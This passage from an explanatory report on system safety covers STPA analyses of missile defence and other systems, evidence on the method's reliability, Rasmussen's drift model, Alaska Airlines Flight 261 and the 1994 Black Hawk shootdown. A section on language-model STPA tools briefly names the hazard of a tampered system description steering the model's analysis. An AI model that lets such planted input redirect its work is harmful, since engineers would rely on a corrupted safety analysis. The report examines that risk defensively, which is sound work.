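| **Unsafe feedback** | The feedback does not adequately show the real context | The launch station's report of live interceptors arrives late |
| **Unsafe control path** | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | A delayed command from an earlier test reaches the launch station |
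| **Unsafe process behaviour** | The process does not receive the command, but acts as if it had | The launch station restarts in a state that accepts launch orders |

Pereira and colleagues described two of these causes, the old track and the late report. The delayed command and the restart are hypothetical, and an analyst who stopped after finding the two real causes might never have looked for them. For a wrongly withheld command, the forms are reversed. In the control path class, for example, the controller gives the command but the process does not receive it.

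The analyst then works in four stages. The first is to write out the general scenarios, and the second is to look for general solutions, such as an extra source of feedback or a mechanical lock. The third is to refine the scenarios into specific causes, and the fourth is to look for solutions to those causes. Considering solutions early can save effort, because a simple design change may eliminate a scenario before anyone has listed all its causes.

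To refine a scenario, the analyst holds the input and output fixed and asks how one could lead to the other, with and without a component failure. On some projects, asking the engineers who know the equipment is enough, and Thomas reports that this took under 15 minutes on one real project. For more rigour, the analyst can go through the parts of a standard controller model: its responsibilities, how it makes decisions, its process model, how it interprets inputs, its current mode, and any other inputs that might override the correct one.

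Thomas demonstrates this on Mars Polar Lander. The unsafe control action is the software shutting down the engines while the lander is in the air. In the unsafe feedback class, the lander is in the air but the leg sensors do not show it. If no sensor has failed, a sensor reports a landing only when its leg shakes hard enough, so the analyst can ask the engineers what could shake a leg that hard in mid-air. One answer is the legs unfolding.

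Thomas knew the answer before he started, so the example shows how the procedure works but is weak evidence that it would have saved the lander. His question has a factual answer, so it would have been harder to set aside than the entry in JPL's fault tree, but someone who knew about the false signals would still have had to hear it.

Thomas acknowledges that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. He also says that every application so far has revealed important scenarios that people had overlooked, including catastrophic flaws in an aircraft's controls found after certification and just before the aircraft entered service. Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* that testing had gone on for eight years. These are the inventor's own summaries, not independent evidence of STPA's quality.

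### What the missile defence assessment found

The real Ballistic Missile Defense System combined early-warning satellites, Aegis warships, upgraded radars and ground-based interceptors. Their developers had worked independently, and each element had an active safety programme. Pereira and colleagues say that joining the elements added complexity and made them more dependent on one another. Some were older systems that now had to work in environments their designers had not planned for.

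The fictional system shows why separate safety programmes cannot deal with this. The launch station's engineers can prove that it ignores launch orders until it receives "fire enable", but they cannot prove that "fire enable" will come only at the right time, because that depends on how fire control retires old tracks and which rules an operator has switched off. Fire control's engineers may not know how long the launch station takes to report a change from simulators to live interceptors, and even a short delay can be dangerous if another element acts on the old status.

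The analysts examined the real system using worksheets that had a space for each of the four types under every control action. They also considered whether any necessary control action was missing between two components. They then checked the requirements, the design and the test records to see whether each danger was possible and whether anything already prevented it. Pereira and colleagues consider it an advantage that this work has a clear end, when the analysts have examined every control action. A fault tree has no such end point. However, if the diagram leaves out a control action, the analysts won't examine it unless they find it in their search for missing ones.

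Pereira and colleagues don't list what they found in the real system. They say the assessment dealt successfully with the risks of joining the elements, gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, and helped plan remedies for the rest. But Leveson writes that it identified several scenarios for an inadvertent launch that neither earlier analyses nor extensive work on the separate elements had found. Some involved component failures and others did not. The agency used the results to plan changes it considered necessary before deployment and field testing.

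Leveson later gave a more dramatic account in a presentation, saying that two people who did not know the system spent five months on the analysis and found so many paths to an inadvertent launch that deployment slipped by six months. Neither the 2006 paper nor Leveson's 2011 book mentions a delay, and the book refers to "several" scenarios. A delay is plausible if the agency had to make changes before deployment, but the six-month figure comes only from Leveson, who invented the method. The published record supports only the claim that the analysts found new dangers serious enough for the agency to plan changes. Outsiders cannot check that claim because the findings remain unpublished.

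### Other military uses

McCarthy (2013) applied the approach to ground-based missile systems in an MIT master's thesis, *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention*. In friendly fire, unlike an inadvertent launch, the crew may intend to fire and every launch command may be correct in form, but the target is an aircraft on their own side. An analyst of such a system would need a context variable for the target's actual identity.

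Six years later the method was still uncommon in the armed forces. Leveson (2019) wrote in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the newer methods were spreading in the car industry and commercial aviation but were "only starting to be used in defense". Most of the military applications Thomas lists concern aircraft. They include a 2017 study of how the US Air Force writes technical requirements for new equipment, a 2019 study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, and a 2021 US Army evaluation of STPA for aircraft safety.

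## How complete and repeatable STPA analyses are

STPA's developers say that it finds more than older methods do. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) describes the causes STPA identifies as a superset of those that other techniques identify. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas wrote that many evaluations had compared STPA with fault trees, failure modes analysis and other methods, and that in all of them STPA found every scenario the other methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. For evidence, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

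A single scenario that a fault tree found and STPA missed would disprove the claim. Confirming it is harder, because a comparison includes only the scenarios that somebody found. A longer list of scenarios also isn't better if the extra ones are wrong or trivial.

### Comparisons with older methods

In the most demanding test, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, chose a system that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor at high pressure. The system had already malfunctioned in service without any component failing, and the analysts did not know what had happened. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the exercise as a blind study to see which of several methods could identify the accident. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, reports that STPA did. The handbook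 adds that in some tests of this kind only STPA found the cause.

This is better evidence than Thomas's Mars Polar Lander example, where he knew the answer in advance. But the test covered one event in one system, and Leveson designed STPA to find that kind of event. A test built around an obscure component failure might have favoured failure modes analysis.

EPRI itself was more cautious. In November 2014 its representatives presented six approaches to a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (Antonescu and Lai, 2015) records them as saying that no single method was sufficient and that engineers had to combine several. The four main approaches were STPA, two forms of failure modes analysis, and event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault. A list of research by Idaho National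 Laboratory includes HAZCADS, a later method from EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories that combines STPA with fault trees.

This shows that the organisation behind the blind study did not think STPA could replace all other methods. The handbook's claim could still be true, since engineers might want a fault tree for other reasons, such as estimating how likely a scenario is.

*STPA to Subsea* (Kim and Lundteigen) cites a comparison at the Japanese space agency in which STPA found everything in the fault tree and more. *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017) compared STPA with the standard industry risk assessment at an aerospace factory introducing a partly automated process. Two teams of similar make-up, sharing as few members as possible, studied the process several months apart. A long-serving company expert led the standard assessment and a newly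 trained employee led the STPA, which should have put STPA at a disadvantage.

Peper concluded that STPA was better suited to modern factories. However, several of his criteria closely resemble STPA's own aims, such as whether an analysis covers more than hardware failures and explains why people acted as they did. Leveson also supervised the thesis.

Researchers outside MIT have obtained favourable results too. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme had four analysts each apply a different method to an invented workplace, then compared the results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the best overall score, although another method raised fewer false alarms. All four methods take a systems approach, so the study does not show how STPA compares with fault trees. Each method also had only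 one analyst, so STPA's score may reflect that analyst's skill rather than the method.

### Agreement between analysts

Researchers can measure how much results depend on the analyst by giving the same problem to several people, or to the same person twice. When practitioners applied STPA and two other systems-based methods on two occasions, STPA produced the longest list of risks. But its stability over time and its agreement with a reference analysis were weak to moderate, and not significantly better than the other methods'.

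*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) gives more detail for CAST, a method for investigating accidents that also uses STAMP's control structures. Thirty safety practitioners in Australia analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The organisers gave them a list of 17 contributing factors and a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links. The practitioners had to match each factor to a link, then classify what had gone wrong with the control or feedback. They repeated the analysis four weeks later.

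On average, they matched 66% of the factors to the same link the second time, far more than the roughly 7% expected from picking at random among 14 links. They gave the same classification only 43% of the time.

The researchers combined such results into one correlation:

(H × R − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M)]

Here H is the number of choices that appear in both analyses, and R is the number of options that both rejected. F is the number of choices that appear only in the first analysis, and M is the number that appear only in the second. A score of 1 means the two analyses are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average score for one person's two analyses was 0.47. Among ten of the more experienced practitioners, the median score between two people was 0.49. The researchers considered 0.8 acceptable.

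Most of the participants were new to CAST and had an hour for each analysis, so experts with more time might do better. But the organisers had already drawn the control structure and listed the factors. An STPA analyst has to produce the control structure and think of the dangerous contexts, which leaves more room to disagree. The paper also describes an earlier study of four independent analyses of South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster, which found that CAST analysts overlapped on 65% of the causes.

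*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports on seminars and workshops that 59 NRC staff attended. It concludes that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results, and that participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. These conclusions draw on participants' feedback and the observations of Thomas, who led the project, so they are weaker evidence than a measured comparison. NRC staff also worried that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' competence, because the agency had no criteria for judging that competence.

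Another remedy is to have several people work separately and then pool their results. Dallat and Salmon tried this with a related method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individuals did poorly, but the pooled analyses were much more accurate. According to the Australian CAST paper, pooling unreliable analyses also collects more false alarms. Some of these may be real hazards, since experts who reviewed the false alarms in Dallat and Salmon's study thought they might be credible risks. Extra false alarms are also less serious than missed hazards, which can lead to deaths, because reviewing them only takes analysts some time.

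### When an analysis is finished

An STPA ends once the analysts have examined every control action. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how many entries this can require. A small system with 20 control actions has 20 × 4 = 80 possible unsafe control actions, and four kinds of loss scenario for each add 320 more entries. A manager can check that none of these entries is blank.

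But the figure of 20 comes from the diagram. If the analyst leaves a control action out of it, the worksheet also omits that action's four questions and 16 possible scenarios, yet still looks complete. An analysis can therefore be complete only relative to the control structure as drawn.

Drawing the whole structure can be difficult even for a well-documented system. In a trial of STPA, the NRC found that the design documents were extensive but lacked key information. For example, an operator presumably had to make certain checks before allowing the reactor's power to rise, but the team had not found the checks, or the reasons for them, in the documents. If an analyst had left out that step, the worksheet would not have shown that it was missing.

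The results also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends an existing analysis of a car's automatic emergency brake. The original covered the sensors, the controller and the brakes, and the extended version adds the people and processes that prepare the data and train the software. This gives the analyst more control actions to examine for dangers. Both diagrams are valid, but an analyst who used only the first would miss mistakes in the training data.

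Older methods have the same limitation, but operators and engineers can at least compare STPA's diagram with their own experience. This makes an omission from the diagram much easier to notice than something a colleague failed to imagine. For example, an operator can point out that a supervisor also has authority to stop the process.

### The dispute over probability

STPA lists dangers without estimating how likely each one is, but American military practice requires that estimate. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers rank each hazard by how severe its result could be and how probable it is. A hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, and it is a high risk if engineers rate it "probable" but a medium risk if they rate it "improbable" (for example, less than one chance in a million over an item's life). The ranking affects how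 senior an official must be to accept the risk.

Leveson's main objection is again that software and people do not fail at random. Bias is another concern because people tend to judge an event unlikely if they find it hard to imagine. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, which builds on STAMP, suggests asking whether an event is plausible instead of how likely it is.

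The case for estimating probability is mostly practical. An analysis with 320 scenarios may contain more problems than anyone has the resources to fix. Whoever chooses which to fix first will probably have an opinion about which are more likely, even if nobody writes it down. A written estimate lets other people challenge that opinion.

The claim that software has no meaningful failure rate is also too strong. A program may respond to a given input the same way every time, but the inputs vary. At the 2014 meeting, committee chairman John Stetkar argued that analysts should define what counts as undesired behaviour and find out how often it occurs. Researchers had tried something like this with the control system of a test reactor in Idaho. In 10,000 simulated runs, the software failed once to order a needed shutdown. If the runs resembled real conditions, the failure rate is probably below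 about 1 in 2,000. But the researchers repeated the case about 100 times without reproducing the failure, so they could not explain it. The test also left out failures of the hardware and operating system.

Mars Polar Lander shows how the two approaches can fit together. Engineers had measured the false signals from the legs, but someone had to identify the software flaw before anyone could use those measurements to estimate the chance of a crash. Thomas and colleagues similarly say that a regulator can use STPA to identify what can go wrong, and then use the findings to help estimate how likely it is.

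The military standard already agrees with part of Leveson's argument, stating that the probability of a software failure is difficult to determine. For software, engineers therefore combine the severity of the result with how much control the software has to determine how rigorously they must design, analyse and test it. An STPA can supply both inputs, so military engineers can use it for software without inventing a failure rate.

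### Language models as analysts

Answering hundreds of similar questions is tedious, but early attempts to give the work to language models produced poor results. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two studies in which about half of the models' output, or less, was correct.

Their own results look much better. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

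The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the hazard list included examples from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the scenarios concerned those hazards. In one, a satellite communication error would prevent the collection of scientific data. The raters accepted all 22 as correct and useful, although the system under analysis was an aircraft's brakes. Several of the scenarios printed in the paper, such as an autopilot malfunction and a structural failure of the wing, are component failures, which older methods would find. The ratings do not show how many real dangers the model missed, and the handbook's examples may have been in its training data.

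The model did better at checking links between hazards and losses. It flagged every link in the handbook's five examples and some that the handbook lacked. In the radiation clinic example, the handbook did not link unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment". A model can help even experts in the method find links they left out.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which ordinary software creates four entries for every control action, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so the tool does not rely on the model to be thorough. They tested five models on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions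 per system. In repeat runs, four of the models mostly stayed within about 12% of their earlier totals.

Each model therefore produced a fairly consistent number of entries, but the number differed between models by a factor of four. This is probably because the software creates the entries from a control structure that the model has drawn. A model that draws a simpler diagram gets fewer questions, so it can answer all of them and still produce less. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more thorough, but they would still be answering questions about their own diagrams.

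Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. They found dangers such as a report going out with unresolved errors or a tampered system description steering the analysis, and from these they derived eight rules for running such a tool. When the tool analysed its own design, it identified all eight of the concerns behind the rules with a pair of stronger models, and three with a weaker pair.

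An early experiment suggested that the models raised more of these concerns when their instructions included the full set of rules, but the result disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under controlled settings. In one comparison, the weaker pair raised six of the eight concerns with no rules and three with the full set. The wording of the system description also made a difference. Three descriptions of the same components, in 66, 227 and 490 words, produced 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions.

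Practising safety engineers have not yet independently scored the tool's analyses. Until they do, nobody can tell how many of the 183 unsafe control actions are real dangers missing from the shorter lists.

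## Rasmussen's account of drift toward the boundary of safe performance

An STPA describes a control structure at one moment. People keep changing how they work after the analysis is finished, so a diagram that was accurate when a system entered service may be wrong five years later. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, named this shift migration and argued that its direction is predictable. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes everyday work as moving gradually toward the limit of safe performance because people are under pressure to save money and effort.

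### Three boundaries and two pressures

Instructions never specify everything about a job, so workers with a target to meet still choose their methods and timing. Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically, and beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept. Crossing the third, the boundary of safe performance, may cause an accident, especially if nobody can reverse the crossing.

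Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from the boundary of economic failure. Workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the boundary of overload. Both pressures move the work toward the boundary of safe performance.

Workers also vary their methods from day to day as conditions change. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The comparison helps explain how a weak pressure can have a large effect. Suppose each week's changes move the work 5 units at random, toward or away from the safety boundary, and the two pressures move it 1 unit toward the boundary. After 25 weeks, the random moves typically add up to 5 × √25 = 25 units in either direction, and the pressures have also added 25. After 100 weeks, the random moves typically add up to 50 units and the pressures have added 100. Over a single week, the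 drift would look like ordinary variation.

### Why Rasmussen does not call it error

Rasmussen doubts that written rules define the correct way of working from which an error departs. He says that people never follow rules to the letter in practice, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. Even nuclear power plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, for reasons that seem sound given their workload. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice. Rasmussen is not surprised that accident reviews often cite human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases.

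Rasmussen's other reason is that if a safety measure had prevented the act that set off an accident, another act would very likely have set it off later. Once daily work has brought a system close to the boundary, a normal variation in one person's behaviour can cause an accident.

This is hard to test, and it understates what a well-chosen fix can do. On the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, an indicator light would have warned the captain that the bow doors were open, no matter why the crew had left them that way. But the light would have been one more safeguard to maintain, and Rasmussen thought that safeguards tend to decay.

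### How safeguards decay unnoticed

Engineers protect hazardous systems with several safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth, so that one breach does not cause an accident. Rasmussen saw a drawback in that breaching one safeguard has no visible effect. A worker who skips a check saves time and sees no harm, so skipping it can become normal. People in another department may be neglecting a different safeguard for the same reason. Whether the first worker's shortcut is safe depends on what the others are doing, which that worker usually cannot see.

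For example, if three independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred demands, all three will fail together once in a million. If two of them have fallen out of use, protection will fail once in a hundred demands, and staff would still see the other 99 pass without harm.

Rasmussen uses the *Herald* to show how separate decisions can combine to cause an accident. His diagram of the accident covers vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and vessel operation. The ship became less stable because the shipyard added equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and passenger managers accepted excess numbers. Operations managers changed the docking procedure by transferring the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais. Standing orders, time pressure and the captain's planning affected how the crew worked, and they came to rely on unsafe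 rules of thumb.

According to Rasmussen, each decision-maker was trying to be cost-effective locally, and none could see the whole system. A less stable ship might still cross safely with its doors shut, and a hurried crew might rely on a rule of thumb for years without an accident, but the combination was dangerous.

The example has two weaknesses. Some of the decisions don't look innocent, because people who accept excess passengers presumably know there is a limit. The diagram also has no dates, so it shows how the decisions combined but not that practice changed gradually. For evidence of gradual change, Rasmussen relies on court reports about Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England.

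### How the accepted limit moves

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the model to hospitals and added a fourth line, an accepted limit that organisations set some distance inside the real safety boundary to stay clear of it. Staff sometimes cross this limit, deliberately or not. If no accident follows, the organisation may gradually accept work beyond the old limit. A painful, well-publicised accident usually moves the limit back inward.

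The risk also depends on how suddenly the work can shift. Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where every bed was full. One patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive care bed, and the patient in that bed was waiting for one on an ordinary ward. The ward patient was ready to go home but was waiting for a ride from a relative. If the hospital had had spare beds, the relative's lateness would not have affected surgery. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks, and Cook and Rasmussen note that running this way can be profitable because it spreads fixed costs over more patients.

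In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears (2017) turned Rasmussen's account into equations using system dynamics, a technique for simulating how quantities build up and affect one another through feedback. In their model, pressure to improve performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance drift, which can lead the organisation to operate at very high risk. Their simulations reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen had described across a variety of scenarios, and further experiments suggested some ways to make the system safer.

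A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how such a feedback loop can work. Put the real safety boundary at 100 and the accepted limit, M, at 80. Pressure makes staff work 4 units beyond the accepted limit, so the work is at W = M + 4. After each quarter without an accident, the organisation moves its limit halfway to where the work has been:

new M = M + ½(W − M) = M + 2

The work starts at 84, moves 2 units a quarter and reaches the real boundary in the ninth quarter. If it can move 5 units further on a bad day, an accident becomes possible in the seventh quarter. Throughout, staff exceed their accepted limit by the same 4 units, so to them nothing seems to be getting worse.

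A simulation of this kind can show that Rasmussen's assumptions are consistent and produce the behaviour he described, but not that real organisations behave this way, because the modeller supplies both the pressures and the boundary. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* used the same technique to model common flaws in safety culture, as a tool for investigating accidents.

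### Vaughan, Dekker and Alaska Airlines Flight 261

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a related idea, the normalization of deviance, in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, although the design did not allow for such damage. The shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's concept describes how people reinterpret a warning sign they have seen, while Rasmussen's describes the pressures that move work toward the boundary, a migration that can happen without any warning sign.

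In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker uses "drift into failure" for an organisation's slow movement toward the edge of safe operation. He draws on Rasmussen and Vaughan, and stresses that official standards can shift along with the work. This distinguishes his idea from Scott Snook's practical drift, in which local practice separates from written procedure.

Dekker's example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 airliner that crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A motor-driven screw in the tail moved a nut up and down to adjust the angle of the horizontal stabiliser. Mechanics had to grease the screw to keep the nut's thread from wearing away, and measure the play between the nut and the screw to see how much of the thread had worn. The table gives the flight hours allowed between repeats of each job, based on the manufacturer's original advice and Dekker's account of the later schedules.

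| Date | Hours between lubrications | Hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| **1960s advice** | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| **1985** | 700 | 5,000 |
| **1988** | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| **1991** | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| **1994** | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| **1996** | 2,550 | 9,550 |

Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines developed the guidance behind these schedules. Dekker says that each extension made sense locally and that nobody broke a rule. He adds that such decisions tend to favour efficiency because an airline can immediately measure the time and money it saves, but can't easily measure how much safety it has given up.

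The figures also illustrate Rasmussen's point about defence in depth. Lubrication slowed the wear, and the checks were supposed to detect excessive wear if lubrication fell short. Lengthening one interval would have been less dangerous if the other had stayed short, but both grew. Mechanics would have greased the screw about twelve times between wear checks under the original advice, but fewer than four times by 1996.

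In 1997 a check of the accident aircraft found the play exactly at the permitted maximum of 0.040 inches. The rules were unclear about what to do, and the maintenance base had no replacement parts in stock. After several shift changes and another check that gave a lower reading, the airline returned the aircraft to service. Technicians did not have to record the measurements, so nobody could follow the wear over time.

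Dekker's claim that nobody broke a rule is more convincing for the intervals than for the maintenance. The recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate lubrication at the previous interval, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. That suggests an ordinary component failure, in which somebody did not do a required job properly. The longer schedule made this lapse much more serious, because when the interval was 300 hours, one missed lubrication would have left the screw without fresh grease for only about 600 hours.

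### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen considers three ways of keeping work within the boundary. The first is to widen the margin with better equipment. He expects people to adapt and use up much of the gain, and cites radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. A driver with better brakes may drive faster. If the new equipment also makes loss of control more sudden, the system can end up less safe than before.

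The second is to run safety campaigns, which counter the pressures for efficiency and less effort. A campaign works only while it continues, because those pressures never stop.

Rasmussen thinks the most promising approach is to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn to cope near it. Similarly, in flight training, a device shakes the pilot's controls when the wing is close to losing lift, and trainees practise recovering. Rasmussen adds that visible boundaries may make work more efficient, because people can operate safely close to a limit they know. A wide margin alone is likely to erode unpredictably under pressure.

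Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, develop this into a feedback system in which managers compare the actual level of safety with an explicit target. This requires a way to measure safety, which Rasmussen accepted was easier in some industries than in others. In a nuclear or chemical plant, engineers can often work out in advance the conditions required for safe operation. For less structured work, he wrote, finding the boundaries was "still a research issue".

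### Can anyone see drift before an accident?

Cook and Rasmussen concede that the exact position of the safety boundary is uncertain in practice, and that only accidents give unambiguous information about it. If nobody knows where the boundary is, a manager cannot tell whether a change in working practice has moved the organisation closer to it. "Drift" may then be only investigators' name for ordinary change that has ended badly. Grotan (2011), in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*, makes a similar point about studies of normal work, where the clues are fuzzier than after an accident and may be missing.

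The objection is too strong as a general claim. The MD-80's nut had a wear limit in thousandths of an inch, and mechanics had a tool for measuring the wear. The measurements varied widely, partly because the airline had made its own tool, but they gave some indication of the boundary years before the crash. An organisation can also see which way work is moving without knowing how far it is from the boundary. Anyone who compared the maintenance schedules in 1996 could have seen that the lubrication interval had grown roughly eightfold. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats Leveson's view that migration is predictable and that organisations can detect it through leading indicators, which are measures that worsen before an accident.

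However, the direction of a change alone does not distinguish drift from successful adaptation. An airline that lengthens a maintenance interval because a part is wearing slowly is managing its maintenance well. Flight Safety Foundation (2022), which bases its model on Rasmussen's, treats adaptation as routine in all systems and says the same pressures and resilience affect both good and bad outcomes. Researchers who start from accidents will find many cases in which small changes preceded a disaster, but those cases do not show how many organisations made similar changes safely.

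It is more useful to ask what evidence supported each change. If mechanics had recorded the wear on every aircraft and found it low, the airline would have had a reason to lubricate less often. A history without accidents is much weaker evidence, and Dekker similarly warns that past success does not prove safety. Suppose an aircraft has a 3 in 10,000 chance of crashing on each flight, which no airline would accept. It would still have about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 flights safely, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05.

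Choosing what to measure can also be difficult. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, considers software operations, where many useful measures are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its effort. He warns that standard anomaly detection methods can confuse a safe trade-off with a build-up of risk. For example, a team might spend 60% of its time on new features, 30% on maintenance and 10% on testing. A shift to 50, 40 and 10 is larger in straight-line distance (0.14) than a shift to 65, 33 and 2 (0.10), but the second removes four-fifths of the testing. Software also changes so often that a detector may be out of date before a rare accident occurs.

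Rasmussen's account contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a particular organisation is drifting toward an accident, which is hard to establish before one happens unless engineers can measure the boundary. The second is that cost pressure weakens safeguards. Researchers can test this without waiting for an accident, for example by comparing how often staff skip the same check in organisations under heavy and light cost pressure.

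## Practical drift and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the crews were experienced, and the same radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, introduced his theory of practical drift to explain the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Leveson, Allen and Storey later tried out STAMP on the same accident in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. They accept much of Snook's account but dispute some of his explanations.

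### The events of 14 April

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and 12 other countries set up Operation Provide Comfort to protect Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. They imposed a no-fly zone on Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, circled over Turkey and tracked the traffic. Its enroute controller handled coalition aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and its zone controller handled those inside. An officer aboard, called the Airborne Command Element, represented the air commander and could order fighters to break off an engagement.

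The Black Hawks entered the zone that morning, checked in with the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside the border. They should have changed their identification code and radio frequency when they crossed into the zone. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers electronic queries so that other aircraft can tell friend from foe. In Mode I, one of several kinds of query, coalition aircraft were supposed to answer with code 42 outside the zone and code 52 inside. The helicopters kept code 42 and stayed on the enroute radio frequency.

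Control of an aircraft was supposed to pass from the enroute controller to the zone controller when it entered the zone. Nobody handed over the helicopters, and the zone controller did not know they were there. When the pilots left Zakhu for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone, they gave their destination by a code name, "Lima". The enroute controller did not know which town that meant and did not look it up.

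The F-15s entered about an hour after the helicopters first crossed the border. Their job was to search the zone for hostile aircraft before other coalition aircraft arrived. By then the helicopters had flown into mountains that blocked their radar and transponder signals. The AWACS computer kept moving their track across the screen at its last known speed and direction, but no longer showed the "H" that marked it as a helicopter.

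Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot detected a low, slow-moving contact. He queried it in Mode I and got no valid answer. He reported the contact to the AWACS, where a controller replied that he had nothing on radar there. The pilot then tried Mode IV, an encrypted query that every coalition aircraft should answer. His display showed a friendly reply for about a second, then none for another four or five seconds. When he reported the contact again, the enroute controller said he now had radar returns there but did not mention that they might be friendly.

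The pilots next had to identify the aircraft by sight, and each made a single pass. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them resemble the Russian-built Hind helicopters that Iraq flew. The lead pilot checked a book of aircraft silhouettes, decided they were Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as a yes, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot told the AWACS they were about to engage, made a last Mode I check and fired. His wingman shot down the other helicopter.

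### What the codes and radios explain

An Air Force accident board concluded that the F-15s received no Mode I reply because the Black Hawks were using the wrong code. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the board's work and rejected that conclusion in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). Given the settings the pilots said they had used, at least some of their queries should have produced a visible reply whatever code the Black Hawks used, and nobody has established why they did not.

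The AWACS equipment did receive friendly replies, beginning about seven minutes before the shootdown. They became more frequent over three minutes and continued without a break for two more. During the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. GAO also interviewed other Black Hawk pilots, who said they routinely used the outside code in the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

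The radio frequency is a similar case. The F-15s had new jam-resistant radios and the Black Hawks did not, so even on a shared frequency the crews could have talked only if the F-15 pilots had switched to an ordinary mode. The operation's flying rules required this for several types of aircraft with older radios but left out the Black Hawk. The task force commander testified that staff had described keeping the helicopters on the enroute frequency as a safety measure. That frequency let them talk to the AWACS crew, but it would protect them from the fighters only if the AWACS crew passed on what they knew.

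### Snook's three accounts

Snook was a lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, and according to Princeton University Press he had been a victim of friendly fire. He first explains the accident at three levels: the individual pilots, the AWACS crew as a group, and the organisation.

At the individual level, Snook explains why the pilots mistook Black Hawks for Hinds by examining what they saw, what they expected to see and what they wanted to see. What they saw was ambiguous. The lead pilot later said his visual identification had lasted three to four seconds, and the wingman said his had lasted two to three. Their training photographs of Black Hawks showed no wing-mounted fuel tanks, and the Army had taken its helicopter photographs from the ground, so they were of little use to someone flying overhead. The pilots expected an enemy because they had heard repeatedly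 that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. Snook argues that they also wanted to see one because peacetime fighter pilots rarely had a chance of combat.

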